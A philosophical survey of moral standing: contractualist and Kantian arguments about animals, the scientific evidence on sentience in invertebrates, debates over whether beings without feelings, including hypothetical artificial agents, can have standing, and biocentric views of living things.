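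Perhaps someone else can speak for those who cannot reason. Scanlon suggests that a trustee could object to proposed principles on a disabled person's behalf. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers go further and compare a trustee's reasoning to an artificial limb, which performs some functions of a missing limb without replacing the person who uses it. Critics reply that if the trustee does all the thinking, it is unclear in what sense the thoughts belong to the disabled person. A trustee could also speak for a dog, a possibility Scanlon leaves open. Carruthers thinks that if animals could have representatives when the rules are chosen, mountains and ancient buildings could have them too.

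His argument about mountains is too quick. A dog's trustee can report that the dog is in pain or afraid, but nothing is good or bad for a mountain, so its trustee would have nothing to report. This also shows that trusteeship protects a being whose interests already count, but does not explain why they count.

Carruthers argues that rational agents would give all human beings the same basic rights, including those who cannot reason, because they would foresee two problems with giving rights only to rational agents. First, there is no sharp line between a baby and an adult, or between an ordinary old person and a very senile one, so unscrupulous people would keep moving the cutoff until rational agents were in danger as well. Second, parents would find it impossible to live by rules that treated their children as property. Rational agents could still exclude animals, because the boundary between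 humans and other species is sharp and excluding animals would not threaten rational agents in the same way.

This may be a good argument for a policy, but like Regan's appeal to a culture of respect, it gives the wrong reason for protecting anyone. Carruthers imagines Astrid, an astronaut who has left Earth forever with her increasingly senile grandfather. He thinks it would be very wrong for her to use her grandfather as a dartboard, and surely it would be wrong because of what the darts would do to him, whatever the effects on rational agents or society. Carruthers recognises this point about animals when he says that ordinary morality condemns cruelty to an animal because of what it does to the animal, not because it distresses onlookers.

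### Rawls leaves animals to another part of morality

Astrid also has a cat and the *Mona Lisa* on board, and Carruthers admits that throwing darts at the cat seems wrong in a way that throwing them at the painting does not. This difference is hard to explain with his contract. The contract can require people to respect the feelings of animal lovers, just as it can require the owner of a fine old building not to deface it, but no animal lover will ever find out about Astrid's cat. This duty also would not rule out factory farming, which mostly happens out of sight. Carruthers leaves the problem unsolved in this chapter and promises to return to it.

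Rawls avoids the difficulty by claiming less for his theory. Early in *A Theory of Justice*, in a passage quoted in *John Rawls (1921-2002) on Moral Status* (2004), he says that even a contract theory covering more of morality than justice would seem to include only relations with other persons. He calls the treatment of animals and the rest of nature a question "of the first importance" and sets it aside. He adds that nobody can tell how far his conclusions will need revision once people understand these other matters.

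At the end of section 77, Rawls says that it is wrong to be cruel to animals and that destroying a whole species can be a great evil. He bases the duties of compassion and humanity on animals' capacity for pleasure and pain and on the kinds of life they can lead. This amounts to a sufficient condition for moral standing, separate from his condition for equal justice.

Rawls does not try to justify these beliefs about animals. He thinks a correct account would depend on a theory of the natural order and humanity's place in it, which he leaves to metaphysics. This division of labour is coherent, but Rawls does not say how to weigh justice against compassion when they conflict. For example, if keeping hens in small cages makes food cheaper for the poorest people, justice may count in favour of the cages and compassion against them.

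### Bringing animals inside the theory

Rowlands wants the contract itself to protect animals. He starts from an argument about luck that he finds in Rawls and calls the intuitive equality argument. If a person is not responsible for having some property, she is not morally entitled to it, and so not to the benefits of having it. Most people accept this about being born into a rich family, and Rawls extends it to natural talent. Rowlands extends it to rationality and membership of the human species. Nobody earns these either, so people choosing principles in the original position should not know whether they will turn out to be human. They would then want rules that protect animals, since any of them might turn out to be one.

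Carruthers rejects a similar proposal of Regan's. He thinks people construct morality in order to live together, so he argues that if the choosers do not know their species, the theory can no longer explain where morality comes from or why people care about it. Rowlands has a reasonable answer, at least for Kantian contracts. He treats the original position as a test of fairness, like having someone cut a pizza without knowing which slice she will get, and such a test need not explain where morality came from.

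His principle about luck is harder to defend. Svolba (2016) argues in *Is there a Rawlsian Argument for Animal Rights?* that Rawls is not committed to it and that it is dubious anyway. Section 77 supports Svolba's reading of Rawls, who makes a claim to equal justice depend on the capacity for a sense of justice, although nobody earns that capacity. The principle also seems too strong. Nobody is responsible for being born with healthy kidneys, but people seem entitled to the good health that comes with them.

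Another problem is that nobody earns sentience either. If the choosers must ignore every unearned property, they should allow for the possibility of turning out to be stones. They would not protect stones, because nothing can go badly for a stone. Animals therefore get protection because the choosers care about how their own lives could go, whatever they turn out to be. The veil of ignorance makes them apply that concern impartially, but it does not show that being able to fare well or badly is what matters. Rowlands still needs a separate argument that this ability is sufficient for moral standing.

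Korsgaard tries to provide one from within Kant's ethics. She does not rely on his universal law test, which asks whether a person could will that everyone pursue her end by the same means. A lying promise fails the test because nobody would believe such promises if everyone made them. Eating animals for pleasure passes because it would still work if everyone did it. But killing people can pass for the same reason, so she concludes that the test is inadequate. A reviewer of her later book, in a piece also called *Fellow Creatures*, complains that she notices a deep tension between Kant and duties to animals and then turns to another of his formulas.

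That formula tells people to treat humanity as an end in itself. Korsgaard argues that when people treat themselves as ends, they take their goals to be worth pursuing because they themselves matter. Many of those goals, such as food, play and freedom from pain, matter to them as animals. So they partly value the good of a creature that can experience and pursue its own good, and other animals are also such creatures. Although only rational beings can make the moral law, the law they make for themselves therefore covers other animals too.

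A member of Korsgaard's audience objected that people might value only the animal nature of *rational* beings. She replied with a thought experiment that the philosopher Allan Gibbard had suggested to her. In it, you are about to lose your reason permanently, but can decide now whether someone will torture you afterwards. Almost nobody could honestly say that the torture would not matter. People also expect *others* not to torture them in that condition. A critic could say that you care only because the victim will be you, but that gives others no reason to refrain.

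Korsgaard's argument begins from the value people place on themselves, so to someone who doubts that people matter at all, it does not prove that animals have moral standing. For those who accept that starting point, it is a good argument that sentience is sufficient for standing. It succeeds where Rowlands's argument does not, because Korsgaard identifies what animals share with people and explains why that gives animals a moral claim.

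### Crabs, octopuses and missing evidence

Few people doubt that dogs are sentient, but this factual premise is harder to establish for crabs and octopuses. In a 2021 report for the British government, Jonathan Birch and colleagues at the London School of Economics reviewed more than 300 scientific studies of cephalopods, which include octopuses and squid, and decapods, which include crabs, lobsters and shrimps.

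They looked for eight indicators of sentience, with a focus on pain. Some concern the nervous system, such as whether the animal has receptors for harmful stimuli, brain regions that combine information from different senses, and connections between the two. Others concern behaviour, such as whether the animal tends its wounds, learns to avoid a place where it was hurt, or puts up with some harm to get a reward. Researchers can also test whether painkillers change its reactions, and whether an injured animal seeks them out.

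The reviewers rated their confidence that each group met each indicator, and counted the indicators on which their confidence was high. Octopuses met at least seven, which the team called very strong evidence of sentience. True crabs met five, which counted as strong evidence, and lobsters and crayfish met three, which counted as substantial evidence. No single indicator was necessary or sufficient for sentience. Meeting more of them made sentience more likely, but a low count could mean that an animal had failed the tests or that nobody had run them. A low count for a rarely studied shrimp is therefore weak evidence against its sentience, just as failing to meet a sufficient condition does not show that a being lacks standing.

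The team recommended that the law protect all cephalopods and decapods, including species with little direct evidence of sentience. Parliament included both groups in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which set up a committee to report on whether ministers have paid due regard to animals' welfare when making policy. The Act did not ban any way of treating animals, so it did not stop restaurants from boiling lobsters alive.

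The same researchers, with Andrew Crump as lead author, published a fuller account of the method in 2022. They kept the eight indicators and reached the same conclusion about true crabs. The same year, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues applied the indicators to insects. Adult flies, mosquitoes, cockroaches and termites met six of the eight, one more than true crabs, and the researchers found no good evidence that any insect failed any of them. The Act does not cover insects, but ministers can add other invertebrates by regulation.

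## Is sentience necessary?

Suppose mosquitoes feel nothing. If sentience is necessary for moral standing, nobody could wrong a mosquito by swatting it. If sentience is only sufficient, mosquitoes might still have standing for some other reason.

### Singer's and Feinberg's arguments from interests

Peter Singer wrote in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that the capacity for suffering and enjoyment is "a prerequisite for having interests at all". He compared a mouse with a stone. A schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road does nothing against its interests, because the stone cannot suffer and nothing he does can affect its welfare. A mouse would suffer, so it has an interest in not being kicked. If a being can feel neither suffering nor enjoyment, Singer concluded, "there is nothing to be taken into account". His argument has two premises:

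1. Only beings with interests have moral standing.
2. Only beings that can suffer or enjoy things have interests.
3. Therefore, only beings that can suffer or enjoy things have moral standing.

The argument is valid, and for a utilitarian the first premise is close to a definition, since having standing just means having interests that count toward the total. The second premise needs support, and the stone example provides very little. As Shelly Kagan points out, a stone has no goals or preferences either, so comparing it with a mouse does not show which missing property explains why nobody can wrong a stone. Someone who thinks being alive is enough for standing could use the same example.

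Joel Feinberg offered more of an argument in "The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations" (1974). He gave two reasons for thinking that only beings with interests can have rights. One is that if a being has a right, others must be able to make claims on its behalf, as a lawyer does for a baby by speaking for the baby's interests. A representative would have nothing to speak for if the being had no interests, so such a being cannot have rights.

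Feinberg's other reason is that a right exists for the good of its holder, so the holder must be able to benefit from it. A being without interests has no good or "sake" of its own, so nobody can harm or benefit it. People may repair a cathedral for the sake of worshippers or tourists, but not for the cathedral's sake.

Neither argument mentions sentience. To exclude plants, Feinberg added that interests are made up of wants and aims, and that these require at least rudimentary awareness. Trees grow according to their own nature, but they have no conscious wants and cannot know satisfaction or frustration. He therefore denied that trees have sakes of their own.

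The argument from representation adds less than it seems to, because Feinberg's representative, like Scanlon's trustee, can speak only for a being that already has interests. Whether anyone can represent a tree therefore depends on whether anything is good or bad for the tree, which is the question the argument from benefit addresses. Both arguments are about rights, and a being might have standing without having rights. But the argument from benefit probably applies to standing too, because acting for a being's own sake usually means trying to benefit it or spare it harm.

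### Goodpaster's objection

Goodpaster accepted that a being must be able to benefit if people are to owe it consideration. He saw why sentience is enough for this but not why it is required. Singer had said that without sentience there is nothing to take into account, and Goodpaster replied that a tree's life is plainly something to take into account. He could also imagine someone representing a tree's need for sun and water against a plan to pave the ground around it. If he is right, trees pass both of Feinberg's tests.

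Feinberg said that a plant needs things in order to perform its functions, and that human interests assign those functions. This is true of a hedge planted for privacy, but hard to believe of a wild oak, which needed water long before anyone had a use for it. Goodpaster thought the interests at stake were clearly the tree's own.

He also objected that Feinberg used the word "interests" in two senses. When Feinberg explained why mere things have no interests, he listed what they lack, including unconscious drives, directions of growth and natural fulfilments as well as wishes and hopes. Trees have at least some of these, so they have interests in this wide sense. When Feinberg turned to plants, he used a narrower sense that requires something like belief or awareness, which excludes trees. It is plausible that only beings with interests in the wide sense can benefit from anything, but Feinberg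 did not show that a being needs interests in the narrow sense to benefit.

The word "interest" is similarly ambiguous in ordinary English. A vaccination can be in a newborn's interest although she takes no interest in it, so something can benefit a being that has no attitude towards it. But the vaccination is good for her largely because it will spare her a painful illness, so the example does not show that something can benefit a being that will never feel anything.

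Goodpaster suspected that people who make sentience necessary are relying on hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad. If hedonism about welfare is true, a being that cannot feel pleasure or pain has nothing to gain or lose, and Singer's second premise follows. But most philosophers reject hedonism, and anyone who does needs another reason to think that a being without feeling has no welfare.

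### Why welfare might require feeling

In *Agential value*, Delon traces sentientism to the thought that moral status protects interests, that interests require welfare, and that welfare presupposes a point of view. When an oak dies of drought, there is no point of view from which this is bad for the oak. Caring about a being for its own sake seems to involve caring how things are for it, and on this account there is no way things are for an oak. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), who reject sentientism, name Dung (2024) as a recent defender.

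This argument is better than Singer's argument about the stone because it explains why an oak's needs might not matter morally. But it leaves unclear how much a point of view requires. A being that sees and thinks but never feels good or bad seems to have one, and perhaps a being with beliefs and goals has one even if it is not conscious.

Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, gives the most careful defence of the claim that a point of view without feeling is not enough for moral standing. He first rejects van der Deijl's simpler explanation of why only conscious beings have welfare, which is that everything good in itself for a being is some way of being conscious. This explanation implies that two people with exactly the same experiences are equally well off. Robert Nozick's experience machine is the standard counterexample. One woman has real friends, while another floats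 in a tank where a machine gives her identical experiences. Most people think the first woman's life is going better. If so, some of what is good for her is not experience, and anyone who thinks sentience is necessary has to explain why a being without experience could not have that kind of good.

Smithies's explanation starts from what philosophers call the resonance constraint. Peter Railton argued that nothing can be good for a person if it would leave her completely cold, even when she was rational and fully aware of it. This does not make welfare a matter of feeling alone, since friendship might be good for someone only if it is real and she also cares about it. Smithies then argues as follows:

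1. A being has a welfare only if it has desires or similar attitudes that give it reasons to act.
2. Desires and similar attitudes give a being reasons to act only by disposing it to feel pleasure in what they are about.
3. Therefore, a being has a welfare only if it has some disposition to feel pleasure.

He assumes that all and only beings with a welfare have moral standing, so it follows that a being with no capacity for pleasure or displeasure has none.

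The main support for the second premise is Warren Quinn's example of a man in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees that is off. He does not want to hear music or news, and he gets no pleasure from turning radios on. Quinn thought this state explains why the man turns on radios but gives him no reason to do so. Smithies agrees and thinks the missing element is pleasure in the thought of radios being on.

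Quinn thought the man lacked something else, the belief that there is some good in turning on radios. Smithies answers that such beliefs are neither necessary nor sufficient for having a reason. Children and animals act sensibly on their desires without judging anything to be good. Huckleberry Finn acts well when he helps Jim escape from slavery, though he believes he ought to turn Jim in. Such beliefs aren't sufficient because an unjustified belief that something is good gives nobody a reason to pursue it, and a justified one only passes on whatever reasons support it. Pleasure needs no further support, so Smithies thinks it can be a basic source of reasons.

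The case of Huckleberry Finn shows at most that people can have reasons without beliefs about what is good. To make feeling necessary, Smithies also has to show that such beliefs never provide reasons, and the argument for this is weaker. A doctor's belief that a drug works may only pass on the justification that clinical trials gave it, but she still has a good reason to prescribe the drug. Chalmers adds that the same worry about where justification begins applies to beliefs about mathematics, and that philosophers have several familiar answers to it. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, points out that a belief about value might get its justification from intuition or from what other people say. Smithies therefore needs the further claim that only feeling can be the original source of a reason. The example of the man with the radios does not establish this, because he lacks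 beliefs about value as well as feeling.

### Conscious beings that feel nothing good or bad

Chalmers tests the necessity claim with imaginary beings he calls Vulcans. They are conscious, so they see, hear and think, but they feel no pleasure, pain, happiness or sadness. The name comes from *Star Trek*, whose Vulcans do have emotions but mostly control them. Chalmers's Vulcans may still have goals. One may work for years on a scientific problem because she judges it important, without enjoying the work or feeling pleased when she solves it.

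As far as Chalmers knows, no human being is conscious but entirely without feelings. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who cannot feel physical pain, also feels little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of positive feelings. Chalmers thinks the possibility of a conscious being without feelings could matter in practice, because engineers might build AI systems that have conscious thoughts or perceptions before they build any that have feelings.

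Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive. He also thinks it would be wrong to kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human, and that a Vulcan's life matters about as much as a human's. If even the first judgement is correct, and the killing wrongs the Vulcan herself, then sentience is not necessary for standing.

Smithies thinks these judgements are unreliable, partly because Vulcans are hard to imagine. Imagining one requires taking away more than bodily pleasures. He borrows the example of an injured motorcyclist whose anaesthetic has numbed all his senses, but who is still pleased that he survived the crash. A Vulcan could not feel pleased, eager, proud or disappointed about anything, so someone who pictures a reserved scientist with a quiet love of her subject is not picturing a Vulcan.

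Smithies also thinks Chalmers's cases confuse moral standing with other kinds of importance. It would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest to shorten a commute, but Smithies does not conclude that the rainforest has standing. In his view, it matters because of its effects on beings that do, and the same could be true of Vulcans. Chalmers answers that killing a Vulcan would be just as bad even if it affected nobody else. Mogensen agrees. He thinks it would be wrong to kill Vulcans to give treats to hamsters, even in a world where no sentient being cares what happens to Vulcans.

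The stipulation answers Smithies's objection in principle, but people cannot suppress their reactions by stipulating facts. Everyone we have met who talks, plans and argues also has feelings, and we developed our horror at killing such beings under those conditions. The judgement about Vulcans is still some evidence against the necessity claim, since many people make it even after understanding the case. It is weaker evidence than the judgement that torturing a dog wrongs the dog, which needs no stipulations.

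Chalmers has another argument that relies less on a direct reaction to Vulcans. He imagines a woman whose joys and sorrows are real but extremely faint. If she matters as much as anyone else, it is odd that she would stop mattering altogether once she lost the last trace of feeling. If she matters much less, then actual people with a narrow emotional range presumably matter less than passionate people, which is hard to accept.

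A sentientist can reply that sentience works like Rawls's circle, where every point inside is equally inside, however near the edge. On this view the woman is inside because she has some feeling, and her projects count as much as anyone else's. The reply is consistent, but it implies that most of her moral importance depends on things a Vulcan also has, such as thoughts and projects, and that these count only in a being that feels. The sentientist has to explain why a faint feeling of satisfaction about one thing should make all her other projects matter. Smithies would presumably answer that a being with no feelings at all has no reasons of its own, which returns the dispute to his second premise.

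Smithies's best case against Chalmers is the Blob, a creature that drifts along the ocean floor. It has conscious sensations and simple thoughts, such as "that is red", but it cannot act and is indifferent to everything, including its own survival. Moving red objects nearer would not benefit it. Smithies thinks even destroying it would not harm it. He compares its life to a permanent coma in which a person hears nothing but a monotonous tune in her head, and says he would not prefer that future to unconsciousness.

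Chalmers is less sure that blobs have moral standing than that Vulcans do. The blob he considers has only occasional experiences of brightness, and he is somewhat inclined to grant it a low degree of standing because any experience may put a being in meaningful contact with something. He is much more confident that conscious thought and conscious agency are each enough for standing. He thinks that killing a "pure thinker", a being that has rich thoughts about mathematics but no senses, feelings or motivation to act, would be about as bad as killing a human being.

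The Blob gives us good reason to doubt that consciousness alone is sufficient for moral standing, but little reason to think that sentience is necessary, because a Vulcan scientist has goals and the Blob has none. Smithies correctly points out that the Blob counts as a Vulcan under Chalmers's definition. But Chalmers can give up the claim that every conscious being has standing and still hold that a Vulcan scientist does. A single conscious being that has standing without sentience would refute the claim that sentience is necessary.

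McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, says it is hard to see how anything we do could affect a Vulcan for good or ill if she experiences nothing as positive or negative. This is convincing for the Blob, but a Vulcan who has spent twenty years on a proof loses something when a rival burns her notes, at least in the sense that she fails to get what she was working for. Whether that failure is bad for her depends on whether she wanted to finish the proof. Neuroscientists distinguish "wanting", which moves an animal to act, from "liking", which involves pleasure, and argue that each can occur without the other. Chalmers takes this as evidence that motivation does not require feeling. Smithies can accept the neuroscience, since he denies only that motivation without feeling gives anyone a reason. But the Vulcan believes that the proof is worth having, whereas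 the man with the radios sees no value in what he does, and Quinn thought this difference important.

### Agents with goals and no consciousness

If a Vulcan has moral standing because of her goals, a being with the same goals but no consciousness might have it too. Philosophers use "zombie" for a being that is as much like a human as possible but has no experiences. Chalmers thinks a driver who can save either one conscious human or five zombies should save the human. He is much less certain when the choice is between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies, though if forced to choose, he would kill the chicken.

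This does not mean he thinks zombies have standing. He points out that he might be wrong about them, and that even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a zombie matters as much as a chicken would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies instead of one chicken. Reluctance to destroy something can therefore come from uncertainty about whether it has standing. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) count a system as meriting moral consideration if, on our evidence, there is a non-negligible probability that it has moral interests in its own right. A zombie could merit consideration in this sense and still have no standing.

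Kagan, who thinks that agency is sufficient for standing, imagines explorers who discover a civilisation of robots on another planet. The robots have complex aims and make plans to achieve them, but they feel nothing. A scientist captures one and prepares to take it apart, and its mother begs him to stop. Kagan thinks it would be horrendous to continue. But a mother's pleading normally expresses terror and grief, and many readers probably forget that nobody in the story feels either. A better test of what agency contributes on its own would use robots that pursue equally complex aims but never plead or cry out.

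Another argument does not rely on such stories. According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argue that leading theories of well-being and of mental states together imply that some artificial systems could have well-being without consciousness. For example, on one theory, a being's life goes well to the extent that it gets what it desires. On another, to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. A system can have that disposition without feeling anything, so if both theories are true, such a system can do well or badly.

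This argument is valid, but one can also deny its conclusion and so reject a premise. The man with the radios is disposed to switch on radios, and it is hard to believe that his life goes better with each one he switches on. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to reject one of the two theories, and Smithies rejects the theory of desire. Taken literally, the two theories might also imply that some very simple devices have welfare. A defender can require more complex preferences, such as ones that fit together into plans and that the agent can revise for reasons. Smithies replies that added complexity makes no difference without feeling, but his opponents deny exactly this, and he does not argue for it at length.

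McClelland cites evidence that emotions can guide people's behaviour even when people don't feel them. An agent without consciousness might have similar states, which lead it to avoid some things and seek others much as pain and pleasure do in us. A sentientist would say these states matter only if the agent feels them. But someone who thinks a state matters because of what it does will have trouble explaining why the agent must also feel it.

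Chalmers wants to grant moral standing to Vulcans and, more tentatively, to deny it to zombies, but Smithies argues that Chalmers cannot explain the difference. If goals without feeling are enough for welfare, zombies have goals too. Chalmers answers that things are meaningful only to a conscious being, so consciousness makes it possible for achievement, knowledge and friendship to be good for someone. Smithies objects that this assumes what it should explain. The objection is fair, but it does not support the claim that sentience is necessary. If nothing explains why Vulcans and zombies should differ, we could exclude both, as Smithies does, or include both. Chalmers says he is open to zombies having some standing.

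### Respect for beings that have no welfare

Mogensen grants Smithies that a being without feelings probably has no welfare, but he attacks the other premise of Singer's argument, that only beings with interests have standing. He starts from a distinction, also due to Quinn, between two parts of morality, caring about the welfare of others and respecting the authority of rational agents to run their own lives, even badly. Many animals are owed only care for their welfare, and Mogensen argues that some possible beings are owed only respect for their authority.

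Mogensen's example is Artemis, who may be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, makes reasonably accurate judgements about what is worthwhile, and acts on them. She knows enough about her situation to choose sensibly, and nobody has manipulated her into holding her values. Mogensen takes this to be enough for autonomy, and he doesn't describe her as feeling anything.

Mogensen's first argument that people can wrong Artemis is about ordinary human beings. If you secretly add a little meat to your vegan housemate's lentil stew because you are worried about her health, you wrong her even if the meat does her good. You wrong her whether she avoids meat for health or ethical reasons, so the duty to respect her choices is not just a duty to let her pursue her own welfare. If respect for autonomy is independent of concern for welfare, he says, there is no reason for it to stop applying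 when an autonomous agent has no welfare.

The last step does not follow. The weight of a vote does not depend on the voter's age, but voters must still reach a minimum age. Similarly, a person might need to have a welfare in order to have a claim to respect, even though the strength of that claim does not depend on how much welfare is at stake. Every autonomous agent we know of has a welfare, so ordinary cases cannot rule this out. Still, sentientists need to explain why having a welfare should be required for a kind of respect that otherwise does not depend on it.

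Mogensen's second argument is that consciousness alone does not explain why killing is wrong. Killing a person painlessly against her wishes is seriously wrong, even if her life is so bad that living longer would not benefit her. It also seems about equally wrong to kill someone old or young, happy or depressed, although some would lose far more than others. Jeff McMahan explains this by saying that the capacity to direct one's own life gives a person standing that does not depend on how good her life is. The same explanation would cover Vulcans, and Mogensen thinks it is better than an appeal to consciousness alone. He imagines a conscious animal fixed to the seabed whose whole mental life is one low, muffled tone. Killing it does not seem comparable to killing a Vulcan, although both are conscious.

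This is the most serious challenge to the necessity claim, because one can accept it without believing that a being without feelings can be well or badly off. A sentientist can answer that Artemis is not autonomous, since on Smithies's view she has no reasons to act on. Mogensen replies that judgements about what is worthwhile can make an action sensible, just as feelings can. This seems right, since people often do what they think they should without feeling any pleasure at the prospect, and we do not regard their actions as senseless. Smithies could say that these people still have feelings elsewhere in their lives, but it is not clear how those feelings would make an action sensible if the action does not depend on them.

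Mogensen does not claim that Artemis could have standing without being conscious, but he worries that respecting autonomy only in conscious beings would be a kind of prejudice. The same interference with the same capacity would then wrong one agent and not another. Goodpaster similarly thought it arbitrary to ignore what is good for a tree just because the tree cannot feel it.

Autonomy itself may require consciousness, in which case the question never arises. Some people with brain damage have blindsight and can guess correctly about objects in a part of the visual field where they consciously see nothing. Such a person does not seem justified in believing that an object is there until she learns that her guesses are reliable. If conscious experience is what justifies beliefs about the world, an agent without it could not be rational in the way autonomy demands. Mogensen finds this argument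 plausible but calls his conclusions tentative. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that autonomous agents must be conscious. Artemis could be a Vulcan, so sentience would still not be necessary.

The difference between welfare and autonomy also affects what people would owe to such a being. Someone who needs money for food has a claim on our help that she would not have if she wanted to give the money to her church, even if she cared more about the church. Claims to help seem to depend on welfare in particular. If Artemis has no welfare, people may have to let her pursue her projects but not have much of a duty to help her with them.

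### Citizens who feel nothing

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar draw a stronger conclusion from Rawls, who in his 1982 lecture counted anyone capable of a sense of justice and a conception of the good as an equal citizen. They argue that neither capacity requires sentience, so an artificial system that felt nothing could in principle be a person in Rawls's sense. They do not think any existing system has these two capacities, and they doubt that the capacities will emerge unless engineers design for them.

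A sense of justice involves acting from principles of justice, not just happening to comply with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a system without experience could do this, although it may seem to require an inner commitment that such a system could not have. They say Rawls wanted to exclude citizens who obey only while it suits them. For that he needed a commitment that would hold when breaking the rules became profitable, and a system could have a reliable disposition of that kind without any feeling. To show that a conception of the good does not require sentience either, they describe an artist who cares about her work and is indifferent to her own happiness. Rawls would count her ends as a conception of the good, and he denied that the intensity of people's desires gives their claims more weight.

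They also answer the objection that nothing could resonate with a being that has no feelings. They think the resonance constraint is attractive because people dislike philosophers telling others what is good for them. If a system can form and revise its own view of what is worthwhile, it would be paternalistic to tell it that none of what it finds worthwhile can be good for it. But paternalism wrongs someone only if she has standing, so a person who doubts that the system has standing will not be moved by the charge. She can also say that she accepts the constraint because of what welfare is, regardless of who has the authority to judge it.

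Their argument from cooperation is better. Suppose non-sentient agents obey the principles of justice, work alongside humans and help produce the wealth that everyone shares. The agents have ends of their own, which a share of the wealth would help them pursue. The human citizens then announce that the agents will get nothing because they have no conscious experience. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think this violates the reciprocity at the centre of Rawls's theory, since the agents have done everything cooperation requires of a citizen. Conscious experience would add nothing to their ability to keep agreements or justify their demands to others.

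This is difficult for a Rawlsian, because Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens could share while disagreeing about the nature of the mind, and requiring sentience would bring that disagreement back. A sentientist who is not a Rawlsian can more easily reply that Rawls was describing human citizens, all of whom he could assume to be sentient, and that a condition sufficient for humans may not be sufficient for all possible beings. For example, being a citizen over eighteen may be enough for a vote in a country where every citizen is human, but that does not settle whether a citizen of some other kind should have one. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar accept that adding a sentience requirement or abandoning Rawls's conception may be defensible, though they argue against both. Their argument shows that sentience is unnecessary for standing only if the two capacities are sufficient for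 standing in any being. On this point, they ask the sceptic to explain why the capacities should count for less without sentience. Smithies has offered an explanation, so the dispute again depends on whether judgements of value can give reasons to a being that feels nothing.

Both capacities are demanding, so they are more plausible as a further sufficient condition for standing than as a necessary one. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer argue, according to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, that at least some moral rights do not depend on consciousness. This is plausible if different rights protect different things. A right against torture would be pointless for a being that cannot suffer, but a right against interference might not be.

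### Doubts about the importance of consciousness

The dispute so far has mostly assumed that felt experience has special moral importance. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar list François Kammerer, Neil Levy and Peter Carruthers among philosophers who doubt this. Kammerer argues that if the mind is entirely material, felt experience is probably not as extraordinary as it seems when we look inward. In that case, our impression that it has a unique value is also suspect, and he thinks ethics should stop relying on that impression. Levy argues that much of what matters in people's lives depends on what their mental states do, such as making information available for reasoning and for controlling their actions. He argues that the way those states feel explains less than people assume.

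A sentientist can answer Kammerer that if neuroscientists discover that agony is a pattern of brain activity, it will be just as bad for the person who has it, just as lightning remained dangerous after physicists discovered that it is an electrical discharge. Kammerer could reply that our only evidence that the feeling makes agony bad comes from introspection, which he distrusts. But the badness of agony is more certain than any theory of how introspection goes wrong, so it would be reasonable to doubt the theory first.

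Levy's argument is harder to answer in this way, because he can agree that pain is bad. The value of many things, such as understanding a subject or keeping a promise, does seem to depend on more than how they feel. The sentientist can reply that these things are good only for someone who also has feelings, but that just restates the claim that sentience is necessary. The example of pain doesn't support that claim. It shows that feeling is enough to make something bad for a being, but leaves open whether anything could be bad for a Vulcan, or whether anyone could wrong Artemis.

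## Living things and ecosystems

Vulcans and Artemis have no feelings, but they can think and choose. An oak cannot do even that. People who believe that an oak has moral standing usually believe it because the oak is alive, and they argue roughly as follows:

1. Every living thing has a good of its own, so events can harm or benefit it.
2. If a being has a good of its own, moral agents have a reason to take that good into account for its sake.
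3. Therefore, every living thing has moral standing.

Philosophers call this view biocentrism. The argument makes life a sufficient condition, so it leaves open whether Vulcans, rivers or machines have standing too.

### The good of an oak

Paul Taylor defended the first premise in "The Ethics of Respect for Nature" (1981), which Attfield reprints. In his account, a thing has a good of its own if something can harm or benefit it "without reference to any other entity". A bulldozer harms a tree by crushing its roots, and watering the soil around the tree benefits it. An organism's good is the full development of its biological powers, so it does well if it is strong and healthy and can cope with its environment through the normal life stages of its species. Taylor accepted that trees have no knowledge, desires or feelings.

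Paul Taylor called each organism a "teleological center of life", meaning that its activities work together toward its own preservation and well-being. He thought that someone who studies one plant or animal for long enough can learn to take its standpoint and judge which events are good or bad for it.

A sentientist may say that there is no point of view from which drought is bad for an oak. Taylor's word "standpoint" does not answer this objection, because when a botanist takes the oak's standpoint, the only point of view involved is hers. Taylor meant that the botanist can use the oak's good as a standard for judging events, and he said that such judgements can be true even if the organism is aware of nothing. That is enough to support the first premise, but it doesn't show that anyone should care how an oak does by that standard.

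### Goodpaster's life principle

Goodpaster denied that sentience is necessary for moral standing and proposed life as the criterion instead. He wrote that nothing short of being alive seemed to him a plausible criterion. This suggests that he thought life was necessary as well as sufficient, though his arguments are almost all about sufficiency.

Goodpaster took his definition of life from the philosopher Kenneth Sayre. A living system stays in a persistent state of low entropy, meaning roughly that it stays highly organised when most things in its position would decay. Metabolism supplies the energy for this, and feedback keeps the system in balance with its surroundings. A living oak uses energy from sunlight to maintain its tissues and closes the pores in its leaves when it is short of water, whereas a felled oak rots. A salt crystal is also highly organised, but it has no metabolism.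 Goodpaster thought the definition was morally illuminating because it suggests that the core of moral concern is respect for things that organise and sustain themselves.

Goodpaster expected critics to say that "life" is too vague to be a criterion. Viruses, for example, have no metabolism of their own. He answered that a criterion does not have to settle every case, and that rationality and sentience have borderline cases too. This seems right, since we can be unsure whether viruses are alive without doubting that oaks are.

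Another objection is that nobody can know what a plant needs. Goodpaster replied with an example from the legal scholar Christopher Stone, who said he could tell when his lawn needed water, because the grass turns yellow and stops springing back underfoot. Stone thought he could judge this more reliably than the Attorney General can judge when the United States needs to appeal a court's decision. The reply works for water, but much of what a gardener calls the lawn's needs are her own wishes for it. Grass left alone flowers and sets seed, for example, and mowing prevents this.

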